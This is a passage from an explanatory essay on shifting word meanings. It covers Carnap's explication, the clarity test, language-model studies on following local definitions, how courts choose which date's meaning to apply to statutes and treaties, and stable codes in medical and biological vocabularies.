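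Belleri recommends that an answer mention any change of meaning. "No, by the definition that astronomers adopted in 2006" is true for both pupils, and the first can see that it doesn't contradict what the teacher said in 1990.

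## Can defining a term before asking fix what it means?

The pupil who asked "Is Pluto a planet?" in 1990 could have asked "Is Pluto a round body that orbits the Sun?" instead. The answer was yes then and is still yes. Replacing a loose word with a more exact expression may keep a question's meaning fixed, but it may also leave out something the pupil wanted to know.

### Carnap's two steps

Rudolf Carnap called this kind of replacement explication. He described it most fully in the first chapter of a 1950 book on probability, which appeared in Czech as *O explikaci* (Carnap, 1968). The first step is to clarify the inexact concept. Someone who wants to replace "salt" should say whether they mean the stuff in the kitchen or the chemist's much wider class of compounds. Someone replacing "true" should say they mean it as in "a true statement", not "a true friend". Examples and informal explanations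 are enough at this stage. For Carnap, a term is clear enough in practice if a listener can correctly predict how the speaker would apply it in most simple, ordinary cases. He complained that philosophers often skip this step when they try to answer questions such as "What is life?"

The second step is to introduce a new concept with explicit rules for its use. Carnap judged the result by four criteria:

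- Similarity: people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one, though considerable differences are allowed.
- Exactness: the rules for using it are exact and connect it to other scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness: it helps people to state general laws.
- Simplicity: it is as simple as the other three criteria allow.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* stresses that all four are matters of degree. Because the starting concept is inexact, Carnap thought it made little sense to ask whether a replacement is correct. In his view, we can only ask how satisfactory it is and whether another would be better.

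### "Fish" and "warm"

Carnap's best-known example is "fish", which he took to have once meant roughly "animal that lives in water". Whales and seals were fish in that sense, and people who said so were right. Zoologists then gave the word a narrower meaning, which Carnap labelled "piscis" to keep the two apart. It covers cold-blooded vertebrates that breathe through gills. In his view, zoologists did not refute the old belief that whales are fish. They changed the rules of the language, although discoveries about animals gave them the reason to. (LaPorte, by contrast, thinks the old usage left whales undecided.)

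Zoologists could have chosen an equally exact concept that still included whales and seals. It would have been more similar to the old one but less fruitful, because animals that live in water have little else in common.

"Warm" went through more stages. People first sorted things into warm and cold, then compared them as warmer and colder, and finally measured their temperature. Suppose someone enters a moderately heated room twice, first from an overheated room and then from the cold. The room feels warmer the second time, but the thermometer reading is the same. Carnap points out that people now trust the thermometer and say they were mistaken in thinking the room was warmer, which shows that "warmer" has come to mean "having a higher temperature".

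He also considers a concept of temperature under which two things have the same temperature whenever they feel the same. This would be closer to the old concept but very inconvenient. It would not give a consistent scale, because water at 20.5°C may feel the same as water at 20°C and the same as water at 21°C, while water at 20°C and water at 21°C feel different from each other.

An exact definition is not enough. Carnap mentions psychologists who defined a quantity by an exact test and later dropped it because they found no laws connecting it with anything else. Even a fruitful replacement can leave out something people still care about. For example, a host who wonders whether guests will feel warm when they come in from the snow needs the old concept of warmth as well as the temperature.

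### How similar is similar enough?

Brun (2016) argues in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* that whether a new concept is similar enough to the one it replaces depends on what the new concept is for. In botany, bananas and aubergines are berries but strawberries and blackberries are not. This definition suits a botanist but not a cook, who would not expect aubergine in a berry dessert. Strawson's objection that explication changes the subject therefore applies when the botanical definition is used in cooking, even if it fails in botany.

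Brun also relaxes the demand for exactness. "Piscis" might have borderline cases, perhaps as many as "fish", and still be the better concept for zoology. So he requires only that the new concept be no vaguer than the old one.

His recipe for an explication is to state the task and its purpose, set the conditions that the new concept must meet, then define the concept and check the definition against the conditions. For the hardness of minerals, the purpose is to identify them easily. Diamond must come out harder than most minerals, and if one mineral is harder than a second and the second harder than a third, the first must be harder than the third. The definition is that one mineral is harder than another if it leaves a visible scratch on it. This mostly meets the conditions, but some minerals resist scratching more in one direction than in another. A steel knife will scratch a kyanite crystal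 along its length but not across it, so "Is steel harder than kyanite?" has two answers even with a clear definition.

Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2017), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, see a deeper conflict between Carnap's criteria of fruitfulness and similarity, because a new concept can teach people something only if it differs from the old one. They illustrate this with the history of logic. Debaters in ancient Athens used many sorts of argument, including analogy and example. Aristotle's definition of a deductive argument covered only those whose conclusions follow by necessity. His formal system was narrower still, covering only two-premise arguments made up of sentences such as "All A are B" or "Some A are not B". Each step made the concept more exact but left out arguments that people went on using.

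They call explication "inherently paradoxical", which seems too strong if Brun is right that similarity depends on purpose. "Piscis" and "fish" can both apply to herring, which matters to both zoologists and fishmongers, and still differ on whales. But their point is a good warning for anyone who defines a term to ask a question, because that person may not know in advance which of the cases the definition excludes will turn out to matter to them.

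### The clarity test

Decision analysts, who study choices under uncertainty, use the clarity test to check whether a question is exact enough. Ronald Howard, one of the founders of the field, suggested imagining a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the past and future but will not make judgement calls. A question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it without first asking what it means. "Will more than 10 millimetres of rain fall into the gauge at Montreal's main airport on 1 January 2030?" comes much closer to passing than "Will it rain a lot in Montreal?"

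Suppose a company wants to build a factory beside a lake, and people in the nearby village ask whether it will harm the fish. The clairvoyant can't answer, because "harm" could mean several things. The villagers might rewrite the question in stages:

| Wording | What the change settles | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Will the factory harm the fish in the lake? | – | – |
| Will the factory reduce the number of fish in the lake? | Harm means fewer fish | Fish that survive but are sick or unsafe to eat |
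| Will the lake hold fewer fish on 1 September 2030 than on 1 September 2026? | The dates, and what to compare | The factory, since a disease could also kill fish |
| Will it hold fewer brown trout at least 20 cm long? | Whether eels, eggs and newly hatched fish count | Other species and young trout |
| Will the fisheries agency report a smaller catch of such trout per net in its September 2030 survey than in its 2026 survey? | Where the lake ends and how to count | The real number of trout, if the nets give a misleading sample |
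| The same, with no answer if either result is unpublished by the end of 2031 | What to do if a survey is missing | Any answer if the agency stops surveying because the trout have gone |

The last version is good enough for practical purposes, and forecasting sites write similar rules for resolving their questions. But the answer could be yes because of a disease unrelated to the factory, or no when the lake is full of trout too contaminated to eat.

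The probability can change a good deal too. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the factory will do what the villagers would later agree was harm. If it does, the catch has a 70% chance of falling, and if it doesn't, a 40% chance. The probability that the catch falls is then

$$0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.49$$

A perfectly calibrated answer to the final question is 49%, but the harm the villagers were worried about had a probability of 30%. Learning in 2030 that the catch had fallen would raise that probability only to about 43%.

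If the villagers had taken Carnap's first step and listed examples of harm, those who eat the trout would probably have mentioned contamination, and nobody would have defined "harm" as a smaller number of fish. The clarity test measures something close to Carnap's exactness, but a question can pass it and still be a poor substitute for the original question. The villagers would do better to ask several precise questions, including one about mercury in the trout and one about catches in a similar lake without a factory.

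### Words inside the definition

Definitions consist of words, and the meanings of those words can change too. Some zoologists now divide Europe's brown trout into many species. If the agency adopted such a classification between its two surveys and gave the lake's trout a new name, its recorded catch of "brown trout" would fall to zero even if no fish had died. The villagers could define "brown trout" as well, but that definition would contain more words, such as "spots" and "fin", whose meanings could also change.

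A later discovery revealed a problem with Carnap's own example, which replaces "fish" with "piscis" and defines a piscis as cold-blooded. In 2015 biologists reported that the opah, a large ocean fish, keeps its whole body warmer than the surrounding water. It therefore isn't a piscis, yet biologists still call it a fish. Dutilh Novaes and Reck point out that the result of one explication can become the starting point of another.

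Nobody can define every word, and Carnap's practical standard suggests stopping when the person asking and the person answering would agree about nearly all the cases likely to come up. But people are bad at foreseeing those cases. In 1990, "Will astronomers in 2010 know of more than nine planets orbiting the Sun?" would have seemed clear to almost anyone. A real clairvoyant would have known about the 2006 vote on the definition of "planet" and asked which definition to use. People who apply the test have to imagine the clairvoyant, and they tend to imagine one who shares their assumptions.

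### Do language models follow a stated definition?

A careful definition is useful only if the system answering the question follows it. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested this with 1,244 human-written items from an earlier benchmark. Each prompt gives a familiar word or symbol a new meaning. In one benchmark item, the model must give the first digit of π after the prompt redefines it as 462. GPT-6 Astra followed the stated meaning in 99.8% of cases, GPT-5.6 Terra in 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 63.0%. When the researchers removed the redefinition, the two GPT models used the ordinary meaning about 98% of the time.

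The strongest of the three models therefore almost always followed a simple definition placed beside the question. But in real documents, the definition may be many pages away. A system that searches a contract for relevant passages often gives the model only a few, and in Wu and Xiao's tests on contracts, those passages included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time.

### When the definition is missing

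To study missing definitions, Wu and Xiao had language models draft multiple-choice questions whose answers depend on a local meaning, then asked each question with and without the definition. The questions came from commercial contracts, the glossaries of 35 Reddit communities, the documentation of a cryptocurrency exchange, and an invented vocabulary for a trading desk and a restaurant group. The invented vocabulary let the researchers compare different kinds of words. These are the error rates without definitions:

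| Kind of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Common word with its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

Common words with new meanings caused more errors than words the models had never seen. This is probably because a model has to infer an invented word's meaning from the context, but can apply the usual meaning to a familiar word.

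The errors were also hard to detect. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 questions wrong at first. When Wu and Xiao asked those 229 questions ten more times each, it gave the same wrong answer every time on 93. Taking the majority answer left 65% of the errors on redefined common words uncorrected.

DeepSeek V4 Flash's stated confidence did not help identify its wrong answers on these words either. Wu and Xiao measured how often a wrong answer came with lower confidence than a right one, where guessing scores 0.5. Stated confidence scored 0.46, and disagreement among the ten answers scored 0.56. LawZero wants doubt about the meaning of a question to appear as uncertainty in the Predictor's answer. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a different kind of system, mostly failed to show such doubt where it was most needed.

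Asking DeepSeek V4 Flash to supply the missing definition barely helped. Its accuracy rose from 70% to 97% with the original definition, but only to 71% with one it wrote from its own knowledge, because that definition corrected 86 answers but made 79 correct ones wrong.

### Why contracts are harder

In one of the contracts, "Trademarks" means only the names listed in an exhibit. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. When asked whether the distributor must report a confusingly similar name that is not on the list, GPT-5.6 Terra answered wrongly without the definition and correctly with it.

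Without definitions, the model got 320 of 1,500 contract questions wrong. Adding the contract's own definitions corrected 163 of these answers, about half, but made 83 correct answers wrong, so accuracy rose only from 78.7% to 84.0%. One reason may be that a contract's definitions often refer to other parts of the document. In one case, the answer depended on an exhibit removed before the contract became public.

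Faulty questions may be another reason. The models that drafted the questions also drafted the official answers, and nobody has checked most of them by hand. One of the researchers reviewed nine contract questions and judged six invalid or unsupported by the source. The nine were not a random sample, since they included many questions on which two checking models had disagreed, but the review still makes the figure of one half uncertain. In a separate set of 671 contract questions, accuracy rose from 77.2% to 98.2% with the contracts' own definitions. A definition evidently helps much more when the answer depends on the definition alone.

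### When a model overrides the definition

A model can also have the definition in front of it and ignore it. Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Ignore Definitions*, tested this in February with 30 short problems in digital logic. In the usual notation, $A + B$ means "A or B", $AB$ means "A and B", and $A'$ means "not A". One problem redefined $AB$ as $A + B$ and asked for a simpler form of $AB + A'B$. Under the new definition, the expression is always true:

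$$AB + A'B = (A + B) + (A' + B) = 1$$

ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both answered $B$, which is correct only in the usual notation. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the new definition here, but in another problem it rejected an unusual definition of "NAND gate", a standard circuit component, and used the textbook one.

On problems of this kind, Claude and ChatGPT scored 85.7% and Gemini 71.4%. Those percentages fit a set of just seven problems, in which case one more mistake would lower a score by 14 points. The examples are better evidence than the scores, and they show that capable models could fail to follow a plain instruction about meaning. GPT-6 Astra's later result suggests that the best models now make this mistake much less often.

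Models may also change a definition without mentioning it. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) removed phrases from definitions in an international standard and asked models whether the altered definitions were correct. The standard defines "standby redundancy" as the use of spare parts that stay inactive until a failure occurs in a primary element. When the researchers deleted "in a primary element", GPT-5.2 accepted the shortened definition but explained it as if the phrase were still there. Someone who left the phrase out on purpose, to cover failures anywhere in the system, might get an answer to a narrower question than the one they asked.

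Carnap's test of practical clarity can catch such mistakes. Before asking the real question, the user can give the model a few cases that the supplied meaning and the usual one classify differently, such as a trademark missing from the exhibit. If the model gets one wrong, it is not using the definition, and its stated confidence may not reveal this.

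## Which date's meaning do courts apply to an old text?

Legislatures define some of the words in their statutes and leave judges to interpret the rest, sometimes a century later. If a word's meaning has changed by then, the judge still has to choose a meaning to decide the case. Courts have therefore developed explicit rules about which date's meaning to use, and these rules vary by country and by kind of text.

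### The meaning at enactment

American federal courts usually give the words of a statute the ordinary meaning they had when Congress passed it. This rule decided *New Prime v. Oliveira* in 2019. Dominic Oliveira drove trucks for New Prime under a contract that called him an independent contractor and required disputes to go to arbitration. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements, but it exempts the "contracts of employment" of seamen, railroad employees and other transport workers. Today the phrase suggests a contract with an employee, so New Prime argued that the exemption did not cover Oliveira.

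The Supreme Court ruled for Oliveira without dissent. The law professor Ronald Mann explains in *Justices uphold arbitration exemption for transportation workers in rare victory* that Justice Neil Gorsuch asked what most people in 1925 would have understood the phrase to mean. Dictionaries, judgments and statutes of the period used "employment" roughly as a synonym for "work", whether or not the worker was an employee.

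Gorsuch's main reason for the rule was that judges who give old words new meanings in effect amend a statute without the votes that the Constitution requires. He had also appealed to fair notice in *Wisconsin Central v. United States* (2018), arguing that people can't rely on a written law if its meaning may change with the latest judge's views.

Fair notice can also count against the rule. A trucking company that read the 1925 Act in 2019 would naturally have given its words their modern meanings. Eskridge, Slocum and Gries (2021) accept in *The Meaning of Sex* that courts may have compelling reasons to apply a criminal law's current meaning, because the people who have to obey it change over time. The argument from democratic authority doesn't have this weakness.

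### Fixed sense, changing reference

*Wisconsin Central* concerned a 1937 Act that taxes railroads and their workers on "any form of money remuneration". The government wanted to tax the stock options that some railroads had begun to give workers. By five votes to four, the Court held that "money" in 1937 ordinarily meant a medium of exchange, which stock is not. The same Congress had taxed "all remuneration" in other industries, so it evidently chose the narrower term for railroads deliberately.

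Justice Stephen Breyer objected in dissent that what counts as money changes. Cowrie shells were once money, and employers might one day pay people in Bitcoin. He saw no reason to limit the Act to the forms of money common in the 1930s. Gorsuch replied that the Act had no such limit. In his view, "money" must always mean a medium of exchange, but what serves as one depends on the facts of the day, so the Act covers electronic transfers of pay even if they were rare in 1937.

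Green (2006), in *Originalism and the Sense–Reference Distinction*, turns this reply into a general theory of constitutional interpretation, using Frege's distinction between a term's sense and its reference. Suppose the only fork on a table lies in the north-east corner. "Remove all forks from the northern half" and "remove all forks from the eastern half" are different rules, but both remove that fork. If somebody moves the fork to the north-west corner, only the first rule still removes it. On Green's theory, the authors of a constitution fix the sense of its words, and later interpreters work out what the words apply to. He notes that the theory works equally well with intension and extension. If $I$ is a term's intension and $w_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, its extension is

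$$E_t = I(w_t)$$

The authors choose $I$, but they have no authority over $w_t$ and may be wrong about it even in their own time.

Green uses the theory to criticise both sides of a 2005 dispute over whether the Constitution's ban on "cruel and unusual punishments" prohibits executing people for crimes they committed before the age of 18. Justice Antonin Scalia argued that the ban's meaning can't change, so the punishments it prohibits can't either. Justice John Paul Stevens argued that the punishments it prohibits can properly change, so its meaning can too. Green rejects their shared assumption that what the ban prohibits changes only if its meaning does. He would treat the founders' own view of which punishments were cruel as informed opinion and weigh it by the quality of their reasons.

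*Justice Gorsuch and Moral Reality* (Green 2019) adds that what a phrase with a fixed meaning applies to may depend partly on moral facts. If flogging has always been cruel, for example, people who denied it in 1791 misapplied their own word. Two judges who disagree about morality could therefore reach opposite results while both sincerely claim to apply the original meaning.

### Two original meanings in *Bostock*

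The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020) shows that judges who all look for a text's original meaning can reach opposite conclusions. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from firing a person "because of" that person's sex, and the Court had to decide whether this protects gay and transgender employees. The justices divided six to three, although all nine looked for the meaning of the words in 1964 and took "sex" to refer to the biological distinction between male and female.

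The majority applied the usual test for "because of", which is whether the outcome would have been different if the employee's sex had been different. By this test, an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men, but would keep a woman who is attracted to men, fires him because of his sex. The majority conceded that perhaps few people in 1964 expected the Act to be applied this way. But few would have expected it to protect men from sexual harassment by other men either, and the Court had held in 1998 that it does.

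Justice Samuel Alito replied in dissent that a survey of every American in 1964 would have found hardly anyone who understood the Act that way. He also pointed out that an employer could refuse to hire gay applicants without knowing whether any of them was a man or a woman. The majority compared this to an application form with a single box for anyone who is either black or Catholic. An employer who rejects everyone who ticks the box discriminates by race and religion, even without knowing which applies to a given person.

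Eskridge and colleagues call the majority's approach intensional, because the majority identifies the concept and then applies it to the people in question. They call the dissents extensional, because the dissenters ask which cases people would have put under the concept in 1964. Eskridge and colleagues argue that only the intensional approach can handle change consistently. Even Alito and Justice Clarence Thomas accept that the right to bear "arms", adopted in 1791, covers modern firearms.

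That seems right about Alito's imagined survey, but it doesn't refute the dissents. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued that the whole phrase "discriminate because of sex" had an ordinary meaning narrower than its words taken one by one would suggest. This is a claim about intension, and the majority agreed that phrases can work this way. It cited a 1931 decision that a 1919 law on stolen "vehicles" did not cover aeroplanes, because in everyday speech the word then meant things that move on land. But the majority found no evidence that the phrase in the 1964 Act had such a special meaning.

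### Dictionaries, text collections and language models

Judges usually look for past meanings in dictionaries of the period. In *Wisconsin Central*, the majority and the dissent quoted the same page of the 1933 *Oxford English Dictionary*. The majority chose the definition of "money" as coin and banknotes, and the dissent chose "possessions of any kind viewed as convertible into money". A dictionary lists the senses a word could have, but seldom shows which one readers would have given it in a particular sentence.

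Searching a large collection of dated texts shows how people used a word at the time. Eskridge and colleagues did this for "sex" and concluded that all the justices in *Bostock* had started from too narrow a meaning. In 1964 hardly anyone used "gender" or "sexual orientation", and "sex" covered much of what those terms cover now. Such searches can mislead, because how often people write about something depends partly on how common it is. If nearly all the "vehicles" in texts from 1919 are carts and cars, that may only mean that aeroplanes were rare.

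Since 2024 some judges have also consulted language models. In May of that year Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, described asking ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" (the answer was yes). *Legal interpretation and AI* (Janeček and Sartor, 2026) reviews the proposals and criticisms that followed. David Hoffman and Yonathan Arbel suggested in 2024 that courts use models to estimate what the parties to a contract meant when they signed it. They argue that this would be cheaper than hearing witnesses and easier for others to repeat. James Grimmelmann and others replied in 2026 that nobody has shown such methods to be reliable or to measure what lawyers think they measure. Brandon Waldon and others would use models only to suggest readings a judge might have missed.

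Catanzaro, in *The Dead Law Theory*, thinks this debate about reliability misses the point. He argues that models manipulate symbols without access to their meaning, and that originalists can't consistently object, because they already treat interpretation as measuring past usage. An originalist could answer that usage is only evidence of meaning. Catanzaro also warns that AI-written text will degrade the collections used to train future models. This is a more serious problem for finding today's meanings than for finding those of 1925, provided the old texts are dated correctly.

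Current models can probably report many well-documented old senses. But a model asked what "contracts of employment" meant in 1925 has very likely been trained on Gorsuch's opinion and many articles about it, so its answer is not independent evidence that he was right. A model trained only on pre-1925 texts could not have been influenced by the opinion, but such models are much weaker and can mix the senses of different decades. It would be safer to have a strong current model collect dated examples, including ones that count against its answer, and let both sides check them. The judge would then rely on what people wrote in 1925 rather than on the model's summary of it.

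### Living trees and living instruments

Courts elsewhere have been more willing to let the meaning of an old text develop. Canada's constitution of 1867 let the Governor General appoint qualified "persons" to the Senate. In 1928 the Supreme Court of Canada held that this excluded women, who could not hold public office under the common law of 1867. The following year Canada's highest court of appeal, in London, reversed the decision. Sharpe explains in *The Persons Case and the Living Tree Theory of Constitutional Interpretation* that Lord Sankey's judgment departed from a long line of cases and called the constitution "a living tree capable of growth and expansion within its natural limits". Honickman (2019) notes in *The Original Living Tree* that Canada's Supreme Court later called the living tree doctrine one of the most fundamental principles of constitutional interpretation.

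The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council's ruling in *Edwards et al. v. Attorney-General for Canada et al* (1929) doesn't require the meaning of "persons" to have changed. According to its headnote, the ruling rests on an examination of the Act itself. Another section of the Act gives a vote to "every male British subject", which suggests that "persons" alone already included women in 1867. On this reading, the earlier judges had mistaken a custom of the time for part of the word's meaning.

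*Tyrer v. United Kingdom* (1978) is harder to explain in this way. In 1972 a court on the Isle of Man had a 15-year-old boy beaten with a birch rod. The European Convention on Human Rights prohibits "degrading" punishment, but when it was signed in 1950 many Europeans thought birching acceptable. The European Court of Human Rights held that the Convention is "a living instrument" which judges must interpret in the light of present-day conditions, and that the birching was degrading. The one dissenting judge, Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, recalled that boys at his own school had not felt degraded by beatings.

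The case for evolving interpretation is strongest for texts that are meant to last and are hard to amend. Changing the Convention requires agreement among many governments, and the people it protects may have little influence over any of them. The main objection is that judges end up deciding what the law should be. Green complains that Stevens never explained when a constitution's meaning should change, how fast or in which direction. Defenders can point to outside standards, such as the penal policies that European states had come to share, which the court relied on in *Tyrer*. Using such standards limits the judges' freedom, but it also holds a state to standards it may never have agreed to.

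Collins (2011), in *Why the Debate Between Originalists and Evolutionists Rests on a Semantic Mistake*, thinks the two sides can be reconciled. In an example he takes from the legal philosopher Michael Moore, a law lets doctors remove organs from consenting donors once they are dead. When the law was passed, everyone identified death by a stopped heart, stopped breathing and loss of consciousness, but doctors have since learned to revive some people in that state. If "dead" always referred to a real condition that the old signs only roughly indicated, those people were never dead in the law's original sense, and judges can protect them without changing the law.

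This works well for "dead", but "employment" has no comparable hidden condition behind it. For harder cases, Collins proposes that later usage can help determine what a word meant all along. The original and current meanings would then nearly always agree, but readers of a new law could not fully know what it meant, which would defeat the purpose of fair notice.

### Texts written to keep up

British courts presume that most statutes are "always speaking". Tax Journal's *News Corp UK & Ireland Ltd v HMRC* explains that judges following this principle take account of changes since a statute became law, even ones nobody could have foreseen. In 1997, for example, the House of Lords held that "bodily harm" in an 1861 Act includes psychiatric illness.

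The principle has limits. British law charged no value added tax on newspapers, and News Corp argued that this covered the digital editions of its papers. *News Corp UK & Ireland Ltd v Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (Hamblen and Burrows, 2023) held that it did not. One reason, according to the UK Supreme Court's summary, was that a printed newspaper is a good and a digital edition is a service. European Union law, which still governed the tax, also let Britain keep its old exemptions but not widen them. The government had already extended the exemption to electronic newspapers from 1 May 2020.

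In 2009 the International Court of Justice interpreted an 1858 treaty that gave Costa Rica a permanent right to navigate the San Juan River, which belongs to Nicaragua, for purposes of *comercio*. Nicaragua argued that in 1858 the word meant trade in goods, which would exclude carrying tourists. The court held that when parties use a generic term in a treaty meant to last indefinitely, they must be presumed to have intended its meaning to evolve. Costa Rica could therefore carry tourists.

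On this reasoning, applying the current meaning can follow the original agreement. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg made a similar point in her *New Prime* concurrence, writing that Congress may design a statute to govern changing circumstances. But drafters rarely say whether they have designed a text that way. Nicaragua could reasonably reply that its negotiators chose *comercio* in 1858 because they knew what it meant.

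## Can stable identifiers keep meanings fixed?

People who build large databases often give each concept a code that is supposed to keep the same meaning even if the concept's names change. Hospitals and biologists have used such codes for decades, so there is plenty of evidence about how well they work.

A knowledge graph is one kind of database that uses such codes. It consists of short statements linking things. In Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, Pluto is Q339, "dwarf planet" is Q2199 and the relation "instance of" is P31, so the statement that Pluto is a dwarf planet is written Q339 P31 Q2199. Editors attach names in any language to the codes and can correct a name without changing the statement. A formal vocabulary is a similar structure that supplies concepts for other people's records. For example, a doctor's software may store a code for pneumonia instead of the word.

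### Codes without meanings of their own

Cimino's *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century* (1998) set out requirements that most later work on medical vocabularies has built on. Each code should have exactly one meaning, which must never change. Editors may rename a concept or mark it as inactive, but they may not delete it. Cimino also advises against reusing codes. If editors gave a retired code to a different disease, anyone looking up the code in an old record would find the wrong diagnosis.

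Some name changes are harmless. When a vocabulary adds "percutaneous pacemaker", its editors can rename the old concept "pacemaker" as "implantable pacemaker", because that is what it meant all along. But they can't rename "non-A-non-B hepatitis" as "hepatitis C". Doctors used the older term for hepatitis that was neither type A nor type B, and a patient given that diagnosis in 1980 may not have had hepatitis C.

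The code should carry no information. Suppose lung diseases have codes beginning with 12, and pneumonia is 1280. If doctors later reclassify pneumonia, its code will be misleading unless it is changed. A decimal scheme like this also allows only ten subdivisions of any category.

Cimino also rejects categories such as "not elsewhere classified", whose meaning depends on what else the vocabulary contains. Adding a code for one rare liver disease removes that disease from "liver disease, not elsewhere classified", even if nobody edits the older entry.

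### Retiring a concept in SNOMED CT

SNOMED CT is a medical vocabulary used in more than 80 countries. It contained more than 378,000 concepts in December 2025, according to *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework* (Lee, Minshall and Lau, 2026). Each concept has a numerical code, a full name that fixes its meaning, and usually some synonyms. Links to other concepts place it in a hierarchy and may also define it. The release files record the date of each change, so a user can reconstruct what the vocabulary contained at an earlier time.

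Editors can often correct a mistake without changing the code. For example, "Removal of device" had the synonym "Replacement of prosthetic device", which is more specific, so the remedy is to retire the synonym. But if correcting a concept's full name might change its meaning, SNOMED International's *Changes to Components* tells editors to retire the whole concept. They then record a reason and, where possible, a link to one or more active concepts. SNOMED International's *Historical Association Reference Sets* defines these links:

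| Reason for retiring the concept | Link and number of successors | What a program can infer about an old record |
|---|---|---|
| It duplicates another concept | SAME AS, one | The two codes mean the same |
| Its full name contains an error | REPLACED BY, one | The successor is the corrected concept, whose meaning may differ |
| It is outdated | REPLACED BY, one | The successor is similar or more general |
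| It is outdated and has several possible replacements | POSSIBLY REPLACED BY, two or more | Any of the successors might apply |
| It is ambiguous | POSSIBLY EQUIVALENT TO, one or more | A successor gives one possible meaning of the record |
| It combines conditions, as in "A with B" | PARTIALLY EQUIVALENT TO, usually two or more | The successors together express the old concept |
| Nobody can tell what it meant | None | Nothing |

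A program can safely exchange two codes linked by SAME AS, but REPLACED BY needs more care. One REPLACED BY link leads from "Evans and Lloyd-Thomas syndrome" to "Normal variation in position". A program that follows it will change a patient's record from a syndrome to a normal variation, which may be right by present medical standards but isn't what the doctor recorded. Editors also use PARTIALLY EQUIVALENT TO for concepts of the form "A and/or B", so a program that replaced such a code with both successors could record a disease the patient never had.

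Successors can be retired too, so programs often have to follow several links in a row. SNOMED International's working pages on *SAME_AS* and *REPLACED_BY* give rules for combining these links. If A is the same as B, and B was replaced by C, then A was replaced by C. If A was replaced by B, and B is possibly equivalent to C or D, then A is also only possibly equivalent to C or D. The combined link is no stronger than the weakest link in the chain. Two REPLACED_BY links in a row still count as REPLACED_BY, even if each step led to a more general concept and lost some detail.

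The counts in Lee and colleagues add up to about 144,000 retired concepts with a recorded reason. Editors retired 38,888 of these as duplicates and 32,800 as ambiguous.

SNOMED International now publishes a new edition of SNOMED CT every month. The release notes for the *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026) don't give a total number of changes, but they report about 400 concepts for chromosome bands, most or all of them new. Among the findings, events and situations that SNOMED CT maps to the International Classification of Diseases, the July edition added 84 concepts and retired 54. Most codes therefore stay the same from one month to the next, but a hospital that keeps records for thirty years will accumulate many retired ones.

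### Merging and retiring terms in the Gene Ontology

The Gene Ontology is a vocabulary for describing what genes and their products do. When its editors retire a term, they keep its code and definition but mark the name and definition as obsolete. They follow rules from the OBO Foundry, which coordinates many biological vocabularies. Under its *Stability of Term Meaning*, a "replaced by" link points to an exact successor and a "consider" link points to an inexact one. A program can follow "replaced by" links automatically, but a person should check "consider" links.

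Editors also have to repair the hierarchy around a retired term. If A is part of B and B is part of C, retiring B means removing every statement that uses B and stating directly that A is part of C.

The Gene Ontology term GO:0000005, "ribosomal chaperone activity", shows why a retired term may have no exact successor. According to INCATools, a collection of software for such vocabularies, the term was retired because it belonged to the branch for molecular functions but referred to a class of gene products and a biological process. Its record lists three other terms, including the one for building ribosomes, but none of them means quite the same as the old term.

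Editors merge two terms when they turn out to mean the same thing. One code survives and the other becomes an alternative code for the same term, so records that use the old code still point to that term. But two terms can have equivalent definitions and still differ in how researchers have applied them. Gene Ontology's *Merging Ontology Terms* therefore tells editors to check the existing records before a merge. If these don't fit the surviving term, the editors should consider retiring the old term instead or asking for a review of the records.

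### Species names "according to" a source

Biologists can't simply freeze the meaning of a species name, because the rules of naming tie it to a preserved type specimen, not to the boundaries of the species. If someone splits a species in two, the part containing the type specimen keeps the old name, which then applies to fewer organisms.

One remedy is to cite a name together with a classification, using "sec.", from the Latin *secundum*, "according to". *Two Influential Primate Classifications Logically Aligned* (Franz, Pier and colleagues, 2016) compares Colin Groves's classifications of primates in the 1993 and 2005 editions of a standard reference book. *Microcebus murinus*, a mouse lemur, appears in both, but in 1993 the species included animals that the 2005 edition assigns to two other species, *M. griseorufus* and *M. myoxinus*. "*Microcebus murinus* sec. Groves 1993" and "*Microcebus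 murinus* sec. Groves 2005" therefore refer to different groups. Nearly one in three names did not refer to the same group in both classifications, even though Groves wrote both.

The labels keep the two groups apart but don't show how they are related. For that, biologists use five relations, exactly one of which holds between any two groups:

| Relation between the old and new groups | Does an animal in the old group belong to the new one? | Does an animal in the new group belong to the old one? |
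|---|---|---|
| They have the same members | Yes | Yes |
| The old group contains the new one and more | Perhaps | Yes |
| The new group contains the old one and more | Yes | Perhaps |
| They overlap, but neither contains the other | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| They have no members in common | No | No |

A program can derive some of these relations from others. If the 2005 *M. griseorufus* lies within the 1993 *M. murinus*, it must also lie within the 1993 genus *Microcebus*. Franz and colleagues supplied 402 relations, and their program worked out the relation for each of the 153,111 possible pairs of groups from the two editions. They stress that the 402 starting relations are expert judgements and that another expert might choose differently.

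### A deer mouse that shrank on paper

In *A scalable exemplar-based method for aligning biological taxonomies*, Rees, Franz and Sterner (2026) estimate such relations automatically by using type specimens as samples. When a checklist treats two older species as one, it usually keeps the unused name as a synonym, and that name has its own type specimen. Their program finds specimens it can place in both checklists and compares the species each specimen falls under in each list.

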